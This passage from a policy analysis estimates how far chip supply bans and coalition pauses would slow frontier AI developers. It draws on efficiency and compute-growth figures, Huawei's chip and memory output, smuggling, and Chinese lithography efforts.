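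The developer can still use better algorithms, so its effective computing power (computing power multiplied by efficiency) triples each year, compared with 7.5-fold annual growth on the old trend. After one year it has 40 percent of the effective computing power it would otherwise have had. After two years it has 16 percent, which is nine times its original level instead of 56 times.

The ban therefore slows the developer without stopping it. If clusters normally grow by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, then

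time needed under the ban = time needed on trend × (1 + ln g ÷ ln a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the numbers above, the developer needs 22 months to make the progress it would normally make in 12.

Epoch AI's newest figures give three possible values for g. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The data-centre figure is probably the best measure here, because a supply ban freezes the size of a developer's clusters. The fivefold figure also includes longer training runs, which an excluded developer could still use.

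In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency rises 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The table shows how many months an excluded developer would need to make a year's normal progress.

| Normal growth of clusters per year | Efficiency ×2 per year | ×3 | ×10 | ×50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
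| 2.5-fold | 28 months | 22 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 3.3-fold | 33 months | 25 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| 5-fold | 40 months | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months |

If the trend is 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power and 10-fold in efficiency, the developer has 30 percent of the trend's computing power after one year and 9 percent after two. It still makes a year's worth of trend progress in 18 months, because most of that progress comes from efficiency. The results in the table depend less on cluster growth than on the efficiency rate, which is harder to measure.

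### How far to trust the efficiency rate

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and finds efficiency gains somewhat higher than earlier estimates. But Ho also reports a criticism of one of his own papers, which assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

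Other estimates differ even more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. The 1.6-fold figure is probably too low here, because an excluded developer could also use better data. If clusters that normally grow 3.3-fold a year stopped growing, a year's progress would take 42 months at the 1.6-fold rate and 15 months at the 60-fold rate.

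A deeper problem is that all these rates come from years when computing power was growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Ho reports that in the paper's experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3×10^16 FLOP. A developer whose clusters had stopped growing would gain less from improvements of this kind, and might discover fewer of them.

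*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sketches a model in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. If computing power stays fixed, capability eventually reaches a ceiling that no further discovery can raise. In that extreme case, a supply ban would work much better than the table suggests.

But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large clusters because they expected clusters to grow, as the same paper points out. An excluded developer would look for different ones. The transformer experiments also used no more than 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated their results to 10^23, which is 100,000 times as much. And Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation. A ban would probably slow a developer by more than the table's middle figure of 18 months per year's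 progress, but it can't be relied on to stop progress.

### Using the installed stock

The example assumes that the developer's clusters stay the same size, but the developer could take over chips that others use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The leading American developers together probably used less than half. If deliveries stopped everywhere and OpenAI doubled its share of the existing chips, the gain would equal about nine months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. To get those chips, OpenAI would have to outbid other customers, or the government would have to make cloud companies give it priority.

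However, AI chips last only a few years, so a long enough ban would shrink the installed stock.

Scher and colleagues argue against controlling only new chips, even though new chips soon outnumber old ones. If the total stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, chips already running at the start provide only 40 percent of computing power at the end. But they argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. A million hidden chips could train the same model whether the rest of the world had two million or 20 million.

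### How long a pause by developer states could last

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to reach the same level.

Both figures rest on a single 2025 chart by Artificial Analysis, which compares the best models from different countries. Converting the lags in the chart into catch-up times requires assuming that the followers will improve as fast as the leader did.

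The 2026 evidence supports the first figure, since recent estimates of China's lag are mostly between four and seven months. For a joint pause, Mistral's score converts roughly to a lag of 11 to 19 months, so "a couple of years" looks a little long. But Mistral would probably need more time than its lag suggests, because it has far fewer chips than the American developers had when they reached its level or soon after. Researchers and surplus chips from the United States could speed it up. One to two years is a reasonable range, but less certain than the estimate for China.

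Catching up is also easier than taking a wide lead. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The largest American site, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. A Chinese company could match a paused American model and then advance more slowly than the Americans would have.

If the United States paused and the suppliers also cut China off completely, the table's middle figures would rise from six months to nine, and the full range would be seven to 20 months. The real gain would be smaller, because Chinese companies already train under export controls and China makes some chips itself. Against Mistral, the same calculation raises the range from 11 to 19 months to about 17 to 29, and France has no comparable AI chip industry. Suppliers would therefore add more to a joint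 American and Chinese pause than to an American one.

### Chinese chips and memory

China is the only state outside the supplier group with a serious chance of replacing what the suppliers withhold. Its leading AI chip designer, Huawei, is publicly confident and expects AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

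In September Wang Tao, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. He said each new generation would roughly double computing power, and Huawei would soon be able to link up to 100,000 chips in one cluster. Another rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admitted that Huawei did not have enough capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

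Independent estimates are much less favourable. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 percent of the computing power it expects from Nvidia's chips. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Half will use a different, slower type of memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in.

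Park argues that Washington cannot slow China much without the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment. The Korean memory makers matter most in the short run because memory is the main limit on China for now. But China's own memory maker, CXMT, is expanding fast. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis forecasts in which CXMT goes from starting 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would then fall from 73-fold to 11-fold in two years.

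Huawei would still be far behind, because Nvidia's chips are improving too. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That is still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

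The investment firm Bernstein is more optimistic about China, and forecasts that it will be able to make more AI chips than it needs by 2028, according to the news site Forkast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's shortage will get worse, and calculates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Part of the disagreement is about demand. If Chinese companies bought few chips, China could supply them all and still make far less than Nvidia. Xu's remark about capacity fits the Council's view better, at least for 2026.

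Chinese chips are also harder to use for training than for running finished models. Epoch recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips, but The Straits Times reports that they are for running its models.

Smuggling has so far helped China more than these figures suggest. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites smuggling and more efficient algorithms as reasons chips are not a permanent chokepoint. It recommends adding limits on training computation and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud.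 Both need the cooperation of the states that host developers and data centres.

How long the chokepoint lasts also depends on what the coalition wants from it. The ban is working if the aim is to keep China behind the United States, because Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. But that output is large if the aim is to keep China below a fixed limit on training. Huawei makes the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in less than a week, and those chips could pass the limit in MIRI's draft in little over a day, so a supply ban came too late to hold China to that limit.

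### China's work on lithography

China's progress on EUV lithography is harder to judge because the claims are mostly leaks about a Huawei-led prototype, and a prototype is a long way from a machine that can run daily in a factory. Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made advanced lithography machines will probably not arrive until after 2030, which would keep SMIC from making anything denser than a 5nm-class chip until at least the end of the decade. A commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China might master EUV by 2030 and then overtake the United States, helped by more plentiful electricity. This is one person's opinion, but the date is only a few years from Epoch AI's.

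Huawei is also trying to manage without EUV by stacking two or more layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4nm chip by 2031. It has begun with phone chips, and its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030.

AI chips will be much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. Epoch calculates that if 70 percent of small phone chips worked, only 12 percent of the largest AI chips made on the same line would. About half of two-layer phone chip stacks would then work, compared with 1 percent of AI chip stacks.

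The coalition could make this route harder by controlling exports of the machines that bond the layers, which are mostly outside export controls now. The leading makers include Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. If LogicFolding works, the Netherlands will have a second product to control, and Austria, which is on neither membership list, will also have a product to control.

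### When each rule fails first

The first threat to a coalition of developer states is a country near the frontier that stays outside it. Without China, the coalition would last about six months. With both the United States and China, it would last perhaps one to two years, or longer if chip suppliers refuse to sell to countries outside it. Either government could also end it at any time by letting its companies resume training.

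A coalition of suppliers fails first if dangerous models are close. From the formula above, a ban on all leading developers delays a given level of ability by

delay = time needed on trend × ln g ÷ ln a

At the middle rates, the ban would delay a dangerous model by about half the time it would take to arrive on trend. If the model were a year away, the ban would gain about six months, as much as an American pause. The ban would gain two years only if the model were almost four years away. It would then have to hold for nearly six years, until about 2032, by which time China might have its own EUV machines or a working substitute. A US-led group that cut off only China would not delay American developers at all.

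Fast gains in efficiency weaken both rules. If efficiency improves 50-fold a year, a supply ban adds less than four months of delay for each year of normal progress. Under the developer rule, efficiency gains let smaller outsiders do more with the chips they have. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years, and many countries could obtain that many.

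A ban helps the suppliers most when efficiency improves slowly. If efficiency only doubled each year, a ban would gain almost 21 months for each year of normal progress, and more if algorithms also stopped improving without larger clusters. The suppliers could then, for many years, hold back a developer that makes no chips of its own, but they could rely on the ban against China only until its memory and lithography improved.
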